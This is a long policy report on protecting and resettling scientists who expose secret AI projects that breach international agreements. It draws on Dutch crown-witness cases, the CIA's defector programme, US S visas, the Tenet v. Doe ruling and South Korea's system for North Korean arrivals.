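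The confidant, Peter R. de Vries, declined a police escort that would have required him to share his schedule four days ahead. He never took up a later offer of an escort only on occasions he chose. The national counterterrorism coordinator was responsible for protecting the two lawyers who worked with him, but prosecutors remained responsible for protecting de Vries. An attacker shot him in July 2021 as he walked to his car after a television broadcast, and he died nine days later.

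The Dutch Safety Board found that the method for assessing threats had contributed to these failures. Analysts rated the likelihood of an attack from one to five, but could give a four or a five only if they knew of preparations. A group with a strong motive and ample means could score no higher than three if it hid its preparations. A foreign intelligence service would probably hide them better than a criminal gang, so this method could seriously understate the danger to someone who reported a state's secret AI project.

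The board also found that officials had not learned enough from the first murder. Managers reviewed Reduan's case, but some of the same problems recurred with Wiersum and de Vries, and nobody formally evaluated how the authorities had handled those two cases. Disagreements over security had turned into personal conflicts, and the people under threat had no independent body to appeal to.

The board made seven recommendations, including the creation of such a body and national control of protection against serious organised crime. It also wanted prosecutors, before making a deal with a crown witness, to weigh the value of the testimony against the danger to everyone around the witness. If they go ahead, protection should be in place by the time the deal becomes public. In the board's view, the state has a special duty of care in these cases because its own decision helps create the danger.

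The Dutch government has since decided to move some protection tasks from prosecutors to the national coordinator, according to Security Management's *Nieuw stelsel van beveiligen personen komt deels tegemoet aan aanbevelingen Onderzoeksraad*. The murders also affected the state's ability to recruit new witnesses. Hollemans wrote in an opinion column, *Oorzaak en gevolg*, that the police could not cope with protecting new crown witnesses and that parliament had put a plan to use more of them on hold.

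A verification body would face a similar timing problem. If it sends inspectors to a secret site, the government will suspect that someone has talked, so the reporter and her close family should ideally leave before then. But a whole family leaving suddenly could also alert the government. Her parents, siblings and friends might have to stay behind, and no host state could send police to guard them.

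## How the United States admits and resettles defectors

The US witness programme would probably reject a scientist who exposed her own government's secret AI project, because she might never testify at a trial. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) runs a separate programme for defectors, which requires neither a trial nor a crime. Its legal basis is section 7 of the CIA Act of 1949, also known as Public Law 110.

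### What section 7 allows

The provision, *Admission of essential aliens; limitation on number* (2019), is now section 3508 of title 50 of the US Code. The CIA's Director, the Attorney General and the Commissioner of Immigration and Naturalization must all agree to admit someone. The US Code still named the Commissioner in 2026, although Congress abolished the immigration service in 2002 and moved its work to the new Department of Homeland Security. An official there presumably gives the third approval.

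The officials must find that admitting the person would serve national security or is essential to the country's intelligence work. The national security ground seems broad enough for a scientist who reveals a rival state's violation of an AI agreement, even if she has never worked for the CIA. Danger to her is not part of the test, so she could fail it even if she were at risk of execution. Someone who exposed a violation by the United States would need a different host country.

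Once the three officials agree, the government must admit the person and their immediate family for permanent residence regardless of other immigration laws, even if they have a criminal record or no visa.

The programme can admit up to 100 people per fiscal year, including relatives. A scientist with a husband and two children would take up four places, so the programme could admit 25 families of that size. That would probably be plenty for people who report violations of AI agreements, although they would share the places with every other defector the CIA wanted to bring in.

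Section 7 gives nobody a right to apply. It also does not cover money, housing or new names, so everything that happens after admission depends on the CIA.

### Why the CIA wanted this power

The CIA's *Essential to the Furtherance of the National Intelligence Mission* (2007), a declassified draft history, begins with Zsolt Aradi, a Hungarian who had spied for the United States in wartime Italy. American officers wanted to reward him with a home in the United States, but immigration quotas gave him no priority. In November 1946 he was number 202 on the Hungarian list, and he did not leave Germany until the spring of 1948.

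Officers had made similar promises to other agents. In September 1946 an internal memo warned them that no US official could guarantee anyone entry, and that agents had taken earlier promises at face value. A verification body would make the same mistake if it offered asylum before a host state had agreed.

Defectors caused further trouble. In 1948 the State Department brought two Soviet pilots to the United States to give information to the Voice of America, the government's foreign broadcaster. When one of them became unhappy and asked to go home, the immigration service arrested him and deported him to the Soviet Union.

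Between 1945 and early 1949, US intelligence moved 38 defectors and former agents out of Germany. It passed some off as ordinary refugees and smuggled others out disguised as American soldiers on leave. Officers in Germany complained that smuggling would make later cases harder, and they wanted Washington to make open arrangements with Latin American governments that were looking for immigrants.

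The CIA (1949) told congressional staff that no existing or proposed immigration law would meet its needs. The House Judiciary Committee considered the section a matter of immigration policy and planned to have it struck from the bill, but it survived. According to the CIA history, the section was meant to let the agency bring in Communist Party members, whom immigration law then excluded.

The CIA used the power sparingly at first. In August 1949 its Director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, told the Attorney General that the power was only for urgent operational needs. He accepted that the CIA was responsible for everyone it brought in and that the government could deport them for later misconduct. The agency admitted two people in 1949 and 1950 combined, and reported the numbers to a Senate committee chairman every quarter.

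Later totals are secret. In 1983, after the public learned that the US Army had helped the Nazi war criminal Klaus Barbie escape from Europe, the Senate intelligence committee asked how the CIA had used section 7. The agency said it had found no evidence of admitting Nazi war criminals this way. It also told the committee how many people had been admitted since 1949, but censors removed the figure from the published history.

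The best public estimates come from former officials. Wise (1989), in *It's Cold Coming Out*, reported that Clair George, who had run the CIA's operations, privately put the number of defectors in the programme at about 750. If all had entered under section 7, the average would be about 19 a year. This average is rough because the 750 may exclude relatives and people who had died, and because the CIA also resettled some defectors under refugee laws. The estimate is consistent with the view of Joseph Augustyn, a former head of the programme. After interviewing him, the Washington Times (2021) reported that the agency had probably never reached its limit.

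### Debriefing and resettlement

Much of the public information about the modern programme comes from Augustyn, who took charge of it in 1999. In interviews he has given details that appear in no official document, but outsiders cannot check most of those details, and he has an interest in defending the programme.

Denson and Wolman (2023) report in *1843* magazine that the CIA treats resettlement as a last resort, partly because a spy who leaves can no longer send new information. When Victor Gundarev, a KGB colonel, offered to defect in Athens in 1986, the CIA first asked him to stay in his job and spy, but he refused. An intelligence service might put the same pressure on an AI scientist, who would be in more danger the longer she stayed in the project.

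The CIA flew Gundarev to a safe house near Washington and questioned him for several months. Officers debrief defectors to collect their secrets and to work out whether a hostile government sent them. This screening has gone badly wrong before. The CIA confined Yuri Nosenko, a KGB officer who defected in 1964, for more than three years, much of the time in a windowless concrete cell. Its interrogators tried and failed to prove that he was a plant.

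An AI scientist's story might be easier to test, because inspectors could visit the site she described. But if her government cleared the site before they arrived, she could look like a liar.

After debriefing, the resettlement office takes over. In The Cipher Brief's *The Dangerous Business of Exfiltrating Spies*, Augustyn said that defectors usually receive a new identity, a house and "a pretty good stipend", with some choice about where to live. The CIA may also teach them English and help them find work. It considers relatives such as a mother-in-law case by case. Officers tell children not to contact anyone from their old lives, and sometimes tell adults not to contact parents or siblings.

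Each defector has a case officer, who deals with anything from medical problems to trouble with the police. Denson and Wolman describe how Augustyn flew to a university to vouch for a defector's child who had no birth certificate, transcripts or test scores. Case officers use a false name and take a roundabout route to meetings in case the defector is a double agent.

Defectors can refuse a new name. Oleg Smolenkov, a Kremlin aide who left Russia with his family in 2017, kept his. The CIA later found that he and his wife had put their real names on the deed to their house in Virginia, which they had bought with nearly $1 million of the agency's money. In 2019, after CNN reported that the United States had extracted a Russian official, Moscow identified Smolenkov and the family had to leave their home. By contrast, Augustyn told The Washington Times that every valuable Chinese defector his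 office handled had agreed to change identity.

Augustyn says that the CIA looks after defectors for life and, unlike the witness programme, never expels them for bad behaviour. This would reassure someone reporting a violation of an AI agreement, but it could put neighbours at risk. Augustyn told Denson and Wolman about a case officer who arrived at a defector's home to find a couple running out of the house, the man holding a meat cleaver. The officer calmed them and persuaded the police to release them. Unlike the witness programme's rules, section 7 does not require officials to weigh dangers to the public before admitting someone.

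The promise of lifelong care is also less secure than it sounds. It does not appear in section 7, and Hillenkoetter's letter accepted responsibility for defectors without saying what support they would get. William Geimer, head of the Jamestown Foundation, a private group that helped defectors, told Wise in 1989 that the CIA was committed to supporting its most important defectors for life if necessary but did not tell them so. He suggested that keeping them unsure made them easier to control. A couple who later sued the CIA for more support lost in the Supreme Court.

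Geimer described three levels of support, with much less for less important defectors. People admitted under Public Law 110, mostly intelligence officers and spies, were well paid. Diplomats, military officers and other officials often received partial support, and CIA staff called them "55s" because 55 is half of 110. Students, artists and minor officials got "a hearty handshake and that's it".

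Andrey Sorokun was a Soviet graduate student who spoke three languages. After debriefing him for four months in Munich, the CIA left him in Manhattan without money, and he found work washing dishes in a noodle restaurant. A junior AI researcher might hold decisive evidence of one violation but have little else to offer an intelligence service. She would need to get a promise of support before telling the service everything she knew.

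### Yurchenko and the Senate inquiry

Vitaly Yurchenko, who oversaw KGB spying in North America, defected in August 1985. Within hours of reaching a safe house in Virginia, he gave officers clues about two Americans who were selling secrets to the Soviets, according to Washingtonian's *The Amazing Story of the Russian Defector Who Changed His Mind* (2018). The clues led to Edward Lee Howard, a former CIA officer who escaped to Moscow, and Ronald Pelton, a former National Security Agency employee who received a life sentence.

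Three months later Yurchenko walked away from his CIA escort at a Washington restaurant. Two days later he held a press conference at the Soviet Embassy, and then flew home. Wise partly blames the Nosenko affair, which had left the CIA so anxious to respect defectors' rights that the escort did not stop him. Some intelligence experts thought Yurchenko was disappointed with life in the United States and upset about a failed love affair. Most counterintelligence officials believed his defection was genuine, but they never settled the question.

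Yurchenko's information remained useful after he returned to the Soviet Union because investigators could check it. Someone who reported an AI violation and then went home might also publicly deny everything, so a verification body should collect documents and other evidence that does not depend on that person's word.

Yurchenko's return prompted the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations to examine how the government treated defectors. The subcommittee's chairman, Sam Nunn, told the CIA's Director in *Letter to William H. Webster from Sam Nunn* (1987) that most people who fled communist countries fell outside section 7. Some of them had valuable knowledge, but no agency was responsible for helping them or using what they knew. Nunn held hearings that October.

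The subcommittee's staff found that the CIA, the immigration service and the State Department often failed to interview defectors properly or help them adjust financially or psychologically. The Los Angeles Times' *CIA Tightens Watch on Soviet Defectors* reported that the failings were particularly serious for "lower-level defectors such as scientists". Webster told the senators that doctors and professors often could not work in their fields because they lacked American credentials. He agreed that most defectors fell into a gap between agencies, and said the CIA had assigned substantially more officers to the ones it did handle.

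This problem could also arise under AI agreements, because a scientist who is crucial to a verification body could still be a low priority for an intelligence service. The verification body and the host state would need to agree in advance which agency would be responsible for her.

The extra officers did not solve the problem. In 1989 Gundarev complained that the CIA had taken more than two years to get his family green cards and Social Security numbers. It had given him a new name but no matching work history, so he could not answer an employer's basic questions. He was considering returning to the Soviet Union. The CIA replied that it had paid him a substantial sum, that some of his complaints were false and that he had rejected its efforts to find him a job.

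Both congressional intelligence committees opened inquiries that year. The CIA said it had increased the programme's budget and staff, hired more people with language skills and improved its counselling. It had also set up an independent board to hear defectors' grievances. Such a board would be useful in any scheme to protect people who report violations of AI agreements. Former officials told Wise that the programme had improved.

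Ten years later, the CIA's Director sent Augustyn to fix it again after hearing that defectors were struggling. Augustyn recalls finding the office "a little bit in disarray". One woman from eastern Europe, whose teeth had been kicked in while she was spying for the United States, was doing menial work to supplement her stipend. Augustyn more than doubled her award.

### Zaporozhsky's return to Moscow

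Augustyn says the CIA has kept the defectors in its care safe, though with some close calls. Russian agents nearly found one, Aleksandr Poteyev, after he bought a fishing licence in his real name. His claim may not cover relatives. Both sons of Ryszard Kuklinski, a Polish colonel who spied for the CIA, died in unexplained circumstances, one in a boating accident and the other in a hit-and-run. Augustyn suspects Russia was involved but offers no proof.

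The programme's best-known failure since Yurchenko involved Alexander Zaporozhsky, a former KGB colonel who defected and later returned to Russia voluntarily. He had helped investigators identify Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who betrayed many of the agency's Russian agents. Zaporozhsky reportedly earned $2 million for his work and lived in a gated community near Baltimore.

Over lunch, Zaporozhsky told Augustyn that former colleagues had invited him to a reunion in Russia and that he had assurances he could return. Augustyn told him he would be arrested. The CIA's head of counterintelligence also tried to dissuade him, but the agency had no authority to keep him in the country. Russian agents seized him when he landed in Moscow in 2001, and a court sentenced him to 18 years of hard labour. His wife died while he was in prison, and he came back to the United States in a 2010 prisoner exchange.

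The Washington Times describes the invitation as a Russian intelligence trick. Homesickness makes such tricks more effective, especially against a scientist whose parents or siblings stayed behind. Shahram Amiri, an Iranian nuclear scientist, also went home from the United States, and Iran executed him. A host state cannot protect a whistleblower by locking her up, so it has to make staying bearable and give her someone she trusts enough to consult before she leaves.

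### The S visa

The S visa, which Congress created in 1994, is a more open way to admit informants. Its rules are public, and the informant does not have to be useful to an intelligence agency.

The S visa has two versions. The S-5 is for people with "critical reliable information" about a criminal organisation or enterprise, according to *S Visa Report Appendix A*, the first annual report on the visa to Congress. They must have shared that information with law enforcement or a court, or be willing to do so, and their presence in the United States must be essential to an investigation or prosecution. The S-6 is for people who have information about terrorist organisations and whose cooperation has put them in danger or will do so.

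A law enforcement agency must request S status for informants, who cannot apply for themselves. It uses the *Interagency Alien Witness and Informant Record*, a form from the US immigration agency, USCIS. The status is temporary, and the law enforcement agency must make another request before the informant can apply for permanent residence. The government can waive most of the usual grounds for keeping someone out, such as a criminal conviction.

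The Immigration and Nationality Act allows up to 200 S-5 and 50 S-6 informants a year, and relatives do not count towards either limit. Together these limits are more generous than section 7's 100 places, but according to USAFacts' *What is a visa?*, the United States issued no S-5 visas in fiscal year 2024. The government released no figure for S-6 visas. The S-5 figure may understate how often agencies use the scheme, because informants already in the country can switch to S status without a new visa.

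Beri and Baker suggested S visas for AI whistleblowers abroad, but the current rules would exclude many of these people. An engineer might qualify if her company had committed a crime by hiding a training run and US prosecutors needed her help. A scientist who exposed a foreign government's secret project probably would not, because breaking an international agreement does not make a government a criminal organisation under US law. Congress could add a category for people who report violations of AI agreements. To make the category useful to a verification body, Congress would also have to let that body request visas or name a US agency that must consider its requests.

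## Whether a secret promise of resettlement can be enforced

The CIA decides how long to support the defectors it resettles. A former diplomat and his wife, known in court papers as John and Jane Doe, challenged this after the agency refused to help them. The U.S. Supreme Court ended their case before trial in *Tenet v. Doe* (2005). Under that ruling, someone who reported a violation of an AI agreement in return for a secret American promise of resettlement would have little hope of enforcing that promise in court.

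### What the Does said happened

No court tested the Does' story. The government neither confirmed nor denied it, although SCOTUSblog's *More on Tenet v. Doe* reported that the government did not dispute it. The couple's lawyers, Hale and Alaniz, gave the fullest version in their *Response to Petition for Writ of Certiorari*, to which they attached a sworn statement by John Doe.

During the Cold War, Doe was a senior diplomat for a country hostile to the United States. While he was posted abroad, he and his wife asked an American embassy contact to help them defect. CIA officers held them in a safe house for nearly 12 hours and pressed them to stay in their posts and spy. In return, the officers promised to bring them to the United States later and ensure their "financial and personal security for life". They said the law required this. When the agreed period ended, the CIA pushed the couple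 into more dangerous work before getting them out.

The Does received new names, housing, health care and a stipend that started at $20,000 a year. In 1987 John Doe found a professional job, and for several years the CIA topped up his salary to $27,000. It stopped paying once he earned that much. He says officials assured him that the stipend would resume if he lost his job.

He lost his job in February 1997, after a corporate merger. He was in his fifties and had a false CV, and security rules limited where he could work. The CIA took nearly four months to answer his request for help, then cited "budget constraints" and suggested a recruitment firm. In August a CIA lawyer gave a different reason, that the couple had already received adequate benefits for their services.

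To save money, the Does went to live with a relative in a former Eastern Bloc country. This was risky, because Doe believed he faced death or life imprisonment in his home country. He found work but quit after running into a man he had known as a state security officer, and the couple returned to the United States.

### Why the courts would not hear the case

The legal obstacle to enforcing such a promise comes from a Civil War spying contract. In 1861 President Lincoln hired William Lloyd to spy behind Confederate lines for $200 a month. Lloyd received only his expenses, and after his death the administrator of his estate sued for the rest. In *Totten v. U.S.* (1876), the U.S. Supreme Court accepted that Lincoln could make such a contract but refused to let anyone sue over it. Both sides had implicitly agreed to keep it secret forever, so a lawsuit would itself break the contract. An unpaid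 spy had to rely on whatever the department that employed him chose to give him.

The government can also protect secrets in court through the state secrets privilege, whose modern rules come from *United States v. Reynolds* (1953). The head of a department must personally consider the evidence and formally ask to withhold it. A judge then decides whether to allow this, and the case can sometimes continue without that evidence. Under the *Totten* rule, by contrast, the judge dismisses the case at the outset, without requiring a formal claim of privilege or looking at the evidence.

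The Does tried to avoid *Totten* by invoking their constitutional right to due process. They wanted the CIA to give them a fair internal hearing and to resume their stipend in the meantime. In *Doe v. Tenet* (2003), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, let the case continue by two votes to one. The majority thought *Totten* barred only claims to enforce a contract, and that the state secrets privilege now governed other cases involving secrets. The CIA had not formally claimed the privilege, and the Does had used false names and revealed few details. The majority accepted that the Does might still lose if the CIA did claim it.

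The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reversed that ruling. Chief Justice Rehnquist wrote that *Totten* bars any claim that depends on proving a secret espionage relationship, whatever the legal theory. He thought the privilege gave too little protection, because even a small chance of disclosure could frighten sources away. Relying on it would also leave the CIA open to "graymail", lawsuits brought or threatened to make the agency pay rather than risk exposing secrets. He added that neither section 7 nor the CIA rules the Does cited contained an enforceable promise of support, so the couple might have lost even if the courts had heard their case.

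Justice Stevens, joined by Justice Ginsburg, agreed with the result but pointed out that Congress could change the rule. He thought that letting courts enforce promises made by officers less senior than a president, with safeguards for secrets, might sometimes serve the national interest. Justice Scalia wrote separately that the rule is jurisdictional, meaning courts have no power to hear these cases. If he is right, a judge would presumably have to dismiss such a case even if the government were willing to fight it on the merits.

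### How far the rule reaches

A 1988 case suggests that the *Totten* rule would cover an AI scientist who had never been a spy. According to the dissent in the Ninth Circuit's *Doe v. Tenet* (2004), another federal appeals court applied the rule to a man who said the CIA had hired him as a saboteur in North Vietnam. The court held that nobody can sue to enforce a government contract that was secret when the parties made it. A secret deal to exchange evidence of an AI violation for resettlement would seem to be such a contract.

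Later cases have not given defectors a way around the rule. In 2009, three Ninth Circuit judges let a lawsuit over the CIA's secret prisoner transfers proceed because it did not depend on a secret agreement between the prisoners and the government. A larger group of judges from the same court narrowly reversed that decision the next year, as Lawfare's *Mohamed v. Jeppesen Dataplan* (2010) reported. The larger group relied on the state secrets privilege and left the exact limits of *Totten* unsettled. In *General Dynamics v. United States* (2011), the Supreme Court extended *Totten*'s reasoning to a dispute over a publicly known contract for a stealth aircraft.

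Murphy (2025) argues in *The Chamber of Secrets* that the Supreme Court has since gone further, and that its ruling against Abu Zubaydah, a torture survivor, means courts will no longer review certain government claims of secrecy. That ruling, which also concerned the state secrets privilege, gives defectors little reason to expect more sympathy from judges.

### Could a court keep the secret?

In *Tenet v. Doe*, the government's lawyers (Clement, Keisler and colleagues) argued that the CIA cannot safely respond to such a lawsuit at all. If it denied every false claim, its silence about the true ones would confirm them. Foreign intelligence services might also identify a source from minor details, or learn how the agency recruits and rewards people.

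Hale and Alaniz replied that courts already handle classified cases. The CIA had given both of them security clearances and had approved the Does' complaint for public filing. William McNair, a CIA official, testified that he had taken part in five to ten trials in secured courtrooms closed to the public. The Does also wanted their hearing held inside the CIA, where secrecy would be easiest. Clement and colleagues objected that a judge could not order that hearing without first finding that the couple had been spies.

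Judge Kleinfeld, who wrote the 2004 dissent, wanted the case dismissed but acknowledged that little "could be worse for our ability to engage spies" than doubt about whether they will get what they were promised.

The case for secrecy is strongest when a foreign government does not know who betrayed it. The case was weaker for John Doe, who said that his country had already condemned him. The need for secrecy is also mainly a reason to avoid public trials, and does not justify making the CIA's own review less fair.

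### The substitutes for a lawsuit

Clement and colleagues suggested that sources could negotiate payment in advance, complain to the CIA's Inspector General or rely on the agency's wish to protect its reputation. The Does would have found it hard to negotiate payment in advance after 12 hours in a safe house. A scientist in an authoritarian state would also struggle to hide a large payment.

The CIA has good reason to keep its promises, because it needs future sources to trust it. But secrecy makes it hard for those sources to find out how the agency treated earlier ones. The public knows about the Does, for example, only because they sued.

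The couple got an internal review, though Hale describes it as a poor one. They appealed to the CIA's Director in December 1997, and an agency lawyer later told Hale that a deputy had rejected the appeal. They then went to a panel of former officials chaired by Richard Helms, a former Director. The CIA refused or ignored their requests to see its rules and records. The panel did not let them appear, but it heard from three people who had worked on their recruitment, handling or resettlement.

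According to Hale, the Director followed the panel's advice and offered the Does some benefits for up to a year, on the condition that they give up all their claims. The Supreme Court wrote only that both appeals failed. Hale says that when he threatened to sue, an agency lawyer asked how he was going to "get around *Totten*".

Hale also asked the Inspector General for an independent review, but knew of none taking place. Under a 2009 policy, the Justice Department refers some allegations to an inspector general when the state secrets privilege blocks a lawsuit. In 2010, the Federation of American Scientists could not immediately establish whether the department had ever done so. The policy might help in other cases, but it may not help defectors, because the government can have a case dismissed under *Totten* without claiming the privilege.

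Congressional inquiries prompted changes to the defector programme in the 1980s, but a committee can only put pressure on the CIA, not order it to pay a particular defector. The CIA answered a Senate staff member's questions about the Does, though Hale thought the reply badly understated their work.

### What protected witnesses can contest

US federal witnesses have a written agreement and a public statute, but they cannot challenge their removal from the program in court either. The prisoner J.S. did get a published investigation by the Inspector General, which the Does did not.

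Canada gives witnesses stronger rights. Under its Witness Protection Program Act, the head of the RCMP must take reasonable steps to notify a protected person before ending protection against their wishes. The person can respond and must receive written reasons. The Act does not rule out judicial review, so the person can challenge the decision in the Federal Court.

| | CIA defector | US federal witness | Canadian witness |
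|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons for ending support | No known right | Yes | Yes, in writing |
| Chance to respond | Internal appeal, under secret rules | Internal appeal | Before the decision |
| Court review | No | No | Yes |

### How to make a secret promise credible

A scheme for people who report violations of AI agreements could keep its promises secret and still make them more reliable than the promise the Does described. It would need a written agreement, an independent reviewer cleared to read it, and money set aside in advance.

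A written agreement would prevent misunderstandings about how long support lasts. In September 1949 the CIA's Director guaranteed the Attorney General that defectors would not become dependent on public welfare before they became citizens. By 1999 the agency's rules normally ended support once a defector was eligible for citizenship, although officials could extend it and the CIA remained responsible for the person's safety. This is much less than the lifetime income the Does say they were promised. Even William Geimer, whose foundation helped defectors, told the Senate in 1987 that the law required lifetime support for people who brought important intelligence.

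Putting the promise in writing does not guarantee that it can be enforced. The CIA's 1997 letter to John Doe mentioned his "contract with this organization", so he may have had a written agreement. If so, it did not get his claim heard in court. An agreement with someone who reports AI violations should specify who will settle disputes and whether support resumes if she loses her job. She could not safely carry a copy, so the reviewer should keep one.

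The reviewer should be independent of the agency that made the promise and have the power to order payment. The reporter should be allowed to see the rules, give evidence and read the decision. This need not expose her. For example, the CIA let Hale read the Director's decision at a secure site near Washington. The guardians who collect debts from hidden witnesses in the US programme are a precedent for such a trusted intermediary.

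States could strengthen reporters' position by creating the scheme by public law and keeping only the names secret. In *Webster v. Doe* (1988), the Supreme Court let a former CIA employee bring constitutional claims under a false name. Rehnquist later explained that the CIA had acknowledged employing him, so his suit did not reveal a secret relationship. The law could also expressly let courts hear reporters' claims in closed session, which is the kind of change Stevens said Congress could make.

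Setting money aside would stop an agency from blaming its budget, as the CIA did. John Doe was roughly ten years from collecting a full state pension when he lost his job. Paying him $27,000 a year until then would have cost about $270,000, before inflation and health care. His lawyers worked for free, but by 2004 they valued their work on the case at more than $1.6 million. A fund could make payments discreetly, much as the CIA paid Doe through a business that issued him ordinary tax forms.

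The fund should not stop supporting a reporter when she becomes a citizen. In 1988 the CIA complained that some defectors were refusing citizenship to keep receiving support. A reporter in hiding needs both a secure right to stay and an income, and should not have to choose between them.

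## How South Korea resettles people who leave North Korea

By March 2026 South Korea had taken in 34,580 people from North Korea, according to the Ministry of Unification's *Settlement Support for North Korean Defectors*. It resettles them under a published law, so a newcomer, unlike a defector in the CIA's care, can look up how long officials may question her, what she will receive and what could end her support.

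South Koreans usually call people who leave North Korea defectors, but most of those who leave have no state secrets to give away. The National Intelligence Service (NIS), South Korea's spy agency, runs a separate process for the few who do.

### Citizenship and screening

South Korea's constitution claims the whole Korean peninsula, so the government treats nearly all North Koreans as citizens who need neither a visa nor an asylum claim. The Immigration and Refugee Board of Canada's *Requirements and procedures for citizens of the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* describes what happens to them, using interviews and South Korean law as it stood in 2021 and 2022. The Ministry of Unification (2024) lists five later amendments, so some details may have changed.

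Most defectors reach South Korea through other countries. Chae Yoon-seo, who fled in 2019, swam across a river into China at night with a smuggler's help. She crossed Laos, Vietnam and Thailand before flying to South Korea. Defectors abroad can apply for protection at a South Korean embassy, which may shelter them while diplomats negotiate their departure. Asia Economy's *Legal Basis Established for Protection and Transfer of North Korean Defectors Abroad* reports that South Korea's parliament voted 202 to 6 in November 2024 to give these transfers a firmer legal basis.

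After they arrive, the NIS checks that they are North Korean and are not spies or ethnic Koreans from China. It can question relatives and, if the applicant consents, take fingerprints. The law limits this screening to 90 days, which can be extended once by 30 days. Specialists gave the Canadian board different estimates of how long it usually takes, from 10 days to three months.

A time limit does not guarantee good treatment. An official at the Database Center for North Korean Human Rights (NKDB), a non-profit, said interrogations used to be "quite violent" but that threats had become rare. Freedom House, an American group that monitors political rights, noted in 2022 that some people had reported abuse in custody.

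### Who gets protection

North Koreans count as citizens of the South and can live there, but only "protected" people get the full package of support. The Minister of Unification normally has 30 days to decide whether to grant someone protected status, after consulting a council of officials. The minister must refuse it to hijackers, drug traffickers, terrorists, murderers, people suspected of faking their escape, and most people who apply more than three years after arriving.

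The minister must also refuse anyone whose protection would probably cause South Korea "serious political or diplomatic difficulties". Like the "state's interests" clause in the Salzburg Forum agreement, this rule could exclude someone who had exposed a powerful country's AI project. States that promise to protect such people should rule out this ground for refusal in advance.

South Korea does not deport people just because it refuses them protected status. By 2019, 280 resettled people lacked that status, about three quarters of them because they had missed what was then a one-year deadline to apply. Such people can still get subsidised housing but not settlement money, and they can apply again within five years if they have new evidence.

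The system failed two North Korean fishermen in November 2019. After they confessed to killing their captain and 15 other crew members, South Korea sent them back against their will within days. It was reportedly the first forced return of its kind. Their constitutional claim to citizenship did little to protect them once officials had skipped the normal screening. The NIS later opened an investigation into its former director over the case.

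In November 2026, South Korea returned six of seven North Koreans rescued from a drifting fishing boat, while the seventh chose to stay (Kim, 2026, *6 rescued North Koreans repatriated by sea*).

### Training, money and a police officer

Newcomers next spend 12 weeks at Hanawon, a guarded resettlement centre. Asia News Network's *Inside Hanawon* describes one site for women in Anseong and another for men in Hwacheon. Newcomers take a 400-hour course on health, South Korean society and job hunting. The centre also provides medical care, schooling and vocational training.

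Many people change their names during screening or at Hanawon. Their identity cards do not show that they came from the North. Anyone whose registration number reflects Hanawon's location can change the number once, presumably because it could reveal where they came from.

The ministry lists these payments. The dollar figures use the exchange rate of October 2026.

| Support | Amount in won | Approximate dollars |
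|---|---|---|
| Basic payment, single person | 8 million | $6,200 |
| Housing subsidy, single person | 16 million | $12,400 |
| Incentives for work and training | Up to 25.1 million | Up to $19,400 |
| Extra help for older, disabled or ill people and some children | Up to 15.4 million | Up to $11,900 |

The ministry's page lists the same amounts as in 2022, but its arrival figures run to March 2026, so some payments may have changed. In 2021 people received 5 million won of the basic payment when they left Hanawon and the rest in three quarterly instalments. The housing subsidy covers the deposit on a rented flat. Some people also qualify for free health care and ordinary welfare payments.

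*Pro-Work Reforms of the North Korean Defector Settlement Support System* (Han, 2023) distinguishes unconditional payments from those that depend on the recipient's actions. Much of the money is conditional. Under the 2021 rates, for example, someone who worked continuously for three years could receive 18 million won in the Seoul area or 21 million won elsewhere.

The minister can end both support and protection if someone becomes a professor or researcher, or acquires assets worth at least 300 million won (about $232,000). That makes sense for a welfare programme, but an AI scientist who found a research job would still need security if her former government was looking for her. A scheme for people who report AI violations should therefore decide on income support and security separately.

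For the first five years, a local police officer protects each person and checks on their wellbeing. The ministry can extend this period. The officer also gathers information in case the newcomer is a threat to South Korea. A human rights lawyer told the Immigration and Refugee Board of Canada that people are "basically under [the] surveillance" of these officers. Someone who has just escaped a police state might therefore hesitate to tell the officer about a worrying phone call from home.

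### People with valuable secrets

The NIS director, rather than the minister, decides whether to protect people who could considerably affect national security. These people include senior regime officials, relatives of North Korea's leader and people with important intelligence in "advanced science" or other specialised fields. A scientist from a secret AI project would fit the last description well.

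The NKDB official said that members of the North Korean elite do not go through the ordinary process and face much more extensive screening. The published rules give the director 30 days to decide after screening ends, but they contain much less detail on how the NIS then houses and guards these people. An AI scientist might therefore depend on an intelligence service's discretion even in a country with a detailed public law.

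South Korea also pays defectors for useful information. In March 2017, the Unification Ministry proposed quadrupling the maximum reward to 1 billion won, then about $860,000, in the first planned adjustment in 20 years, DW reported. The proposed maximum is 125 times the basic settlement payment, but only about a year and a half of median pay for an Anthropic engineer.

Large rewards could help compensate a scientist for a lost career but, like offers of asylum, they might tempt people to invent or exaggerate a violation. A verification body could reduce that risk by paying most of a reward only after inspectors confirm the violation, but the scientist should receive protection before the inspection.

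### Why so few people now arrive

Arrivals peaked in 2009. The ministry's annual figures show that they fell sharply in 2012 and collapsed in 2020. The figure for the first half of 2026 comes from an AFP report published by Noovo Info, *En Corée du Nord, un effondrement des défections vers le Sud* (2026).

| Period | Arrivals |
|---|---|
| 2009 | 2,914 |
| 2011 | 2,706 |
| 2012 | 1,502 |
| 2019 | 1,047 |
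| 2020 | 229 |
| 2021 | 63 |
| 2022 | 67 |
| 2023 | 196 |
| 2024 | 236 |
| 2025 | 223 |
| January–June 2026 | 63 |

Kim Jong-un, who took power in 2011, tightened control of the 1,415-kilometre border with China, which had been the main way out. North Korea built fences, installed cameras and laid strips of sand that preserve footprints. It closed the border during the pandemic, and arrivals in South Korea never returned to their earlier level. China has reportedly added hundreds of facial-recognition cameras and more patrols on its side.

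South Korea had plenty of room for defectors throughout the collapse in arrivals. Hanawon was only about 3 per cent full in January 2023, according to Jang, a reporter for Asia Economy. In December 2025 the ministry decided to merge the two sites in 2026, according to The Korea Times' *S. Korea to merge defector resettlement centers as arrivals from North decline* (2025). The ministry still lists 900 police protection officers, more than the 785 people who arrived between 2021 and 2025.

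Even the recent arrivals may know little about current events in the North. An official who works on North Korean intelligence said that most of them had lived in China for at least ten years (이, 2026, *북중 접경 탈북 사실상 완전 사라져*). This lack of current knowledge is a serious loss for South Korea, because people who leave are a main source of information about the North.

A government hiding an AI project would probably watch its scientists even more closely than villagers near a border, so an offer of resettlement would mainly help scientists who could travel abroad or already lived there. A verification body would therefore need a way to reach them on foreign trips, and states hiding violations might respond by stopping the trips.

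### The dispute over the word "defector"

South Korea's current government wants to stop using the word "defector". Early in 2026 the Unification Ministry adopted *bukhyangmin*, a term for people whose hometowns are in the North. In March it began using "North Korean-born citizens" in English. On 12 November a parliamentary committee took up a bill that would put the Korean term into law (Bahk, 2026, *Clash over NK defector label fuels debate over identity*).

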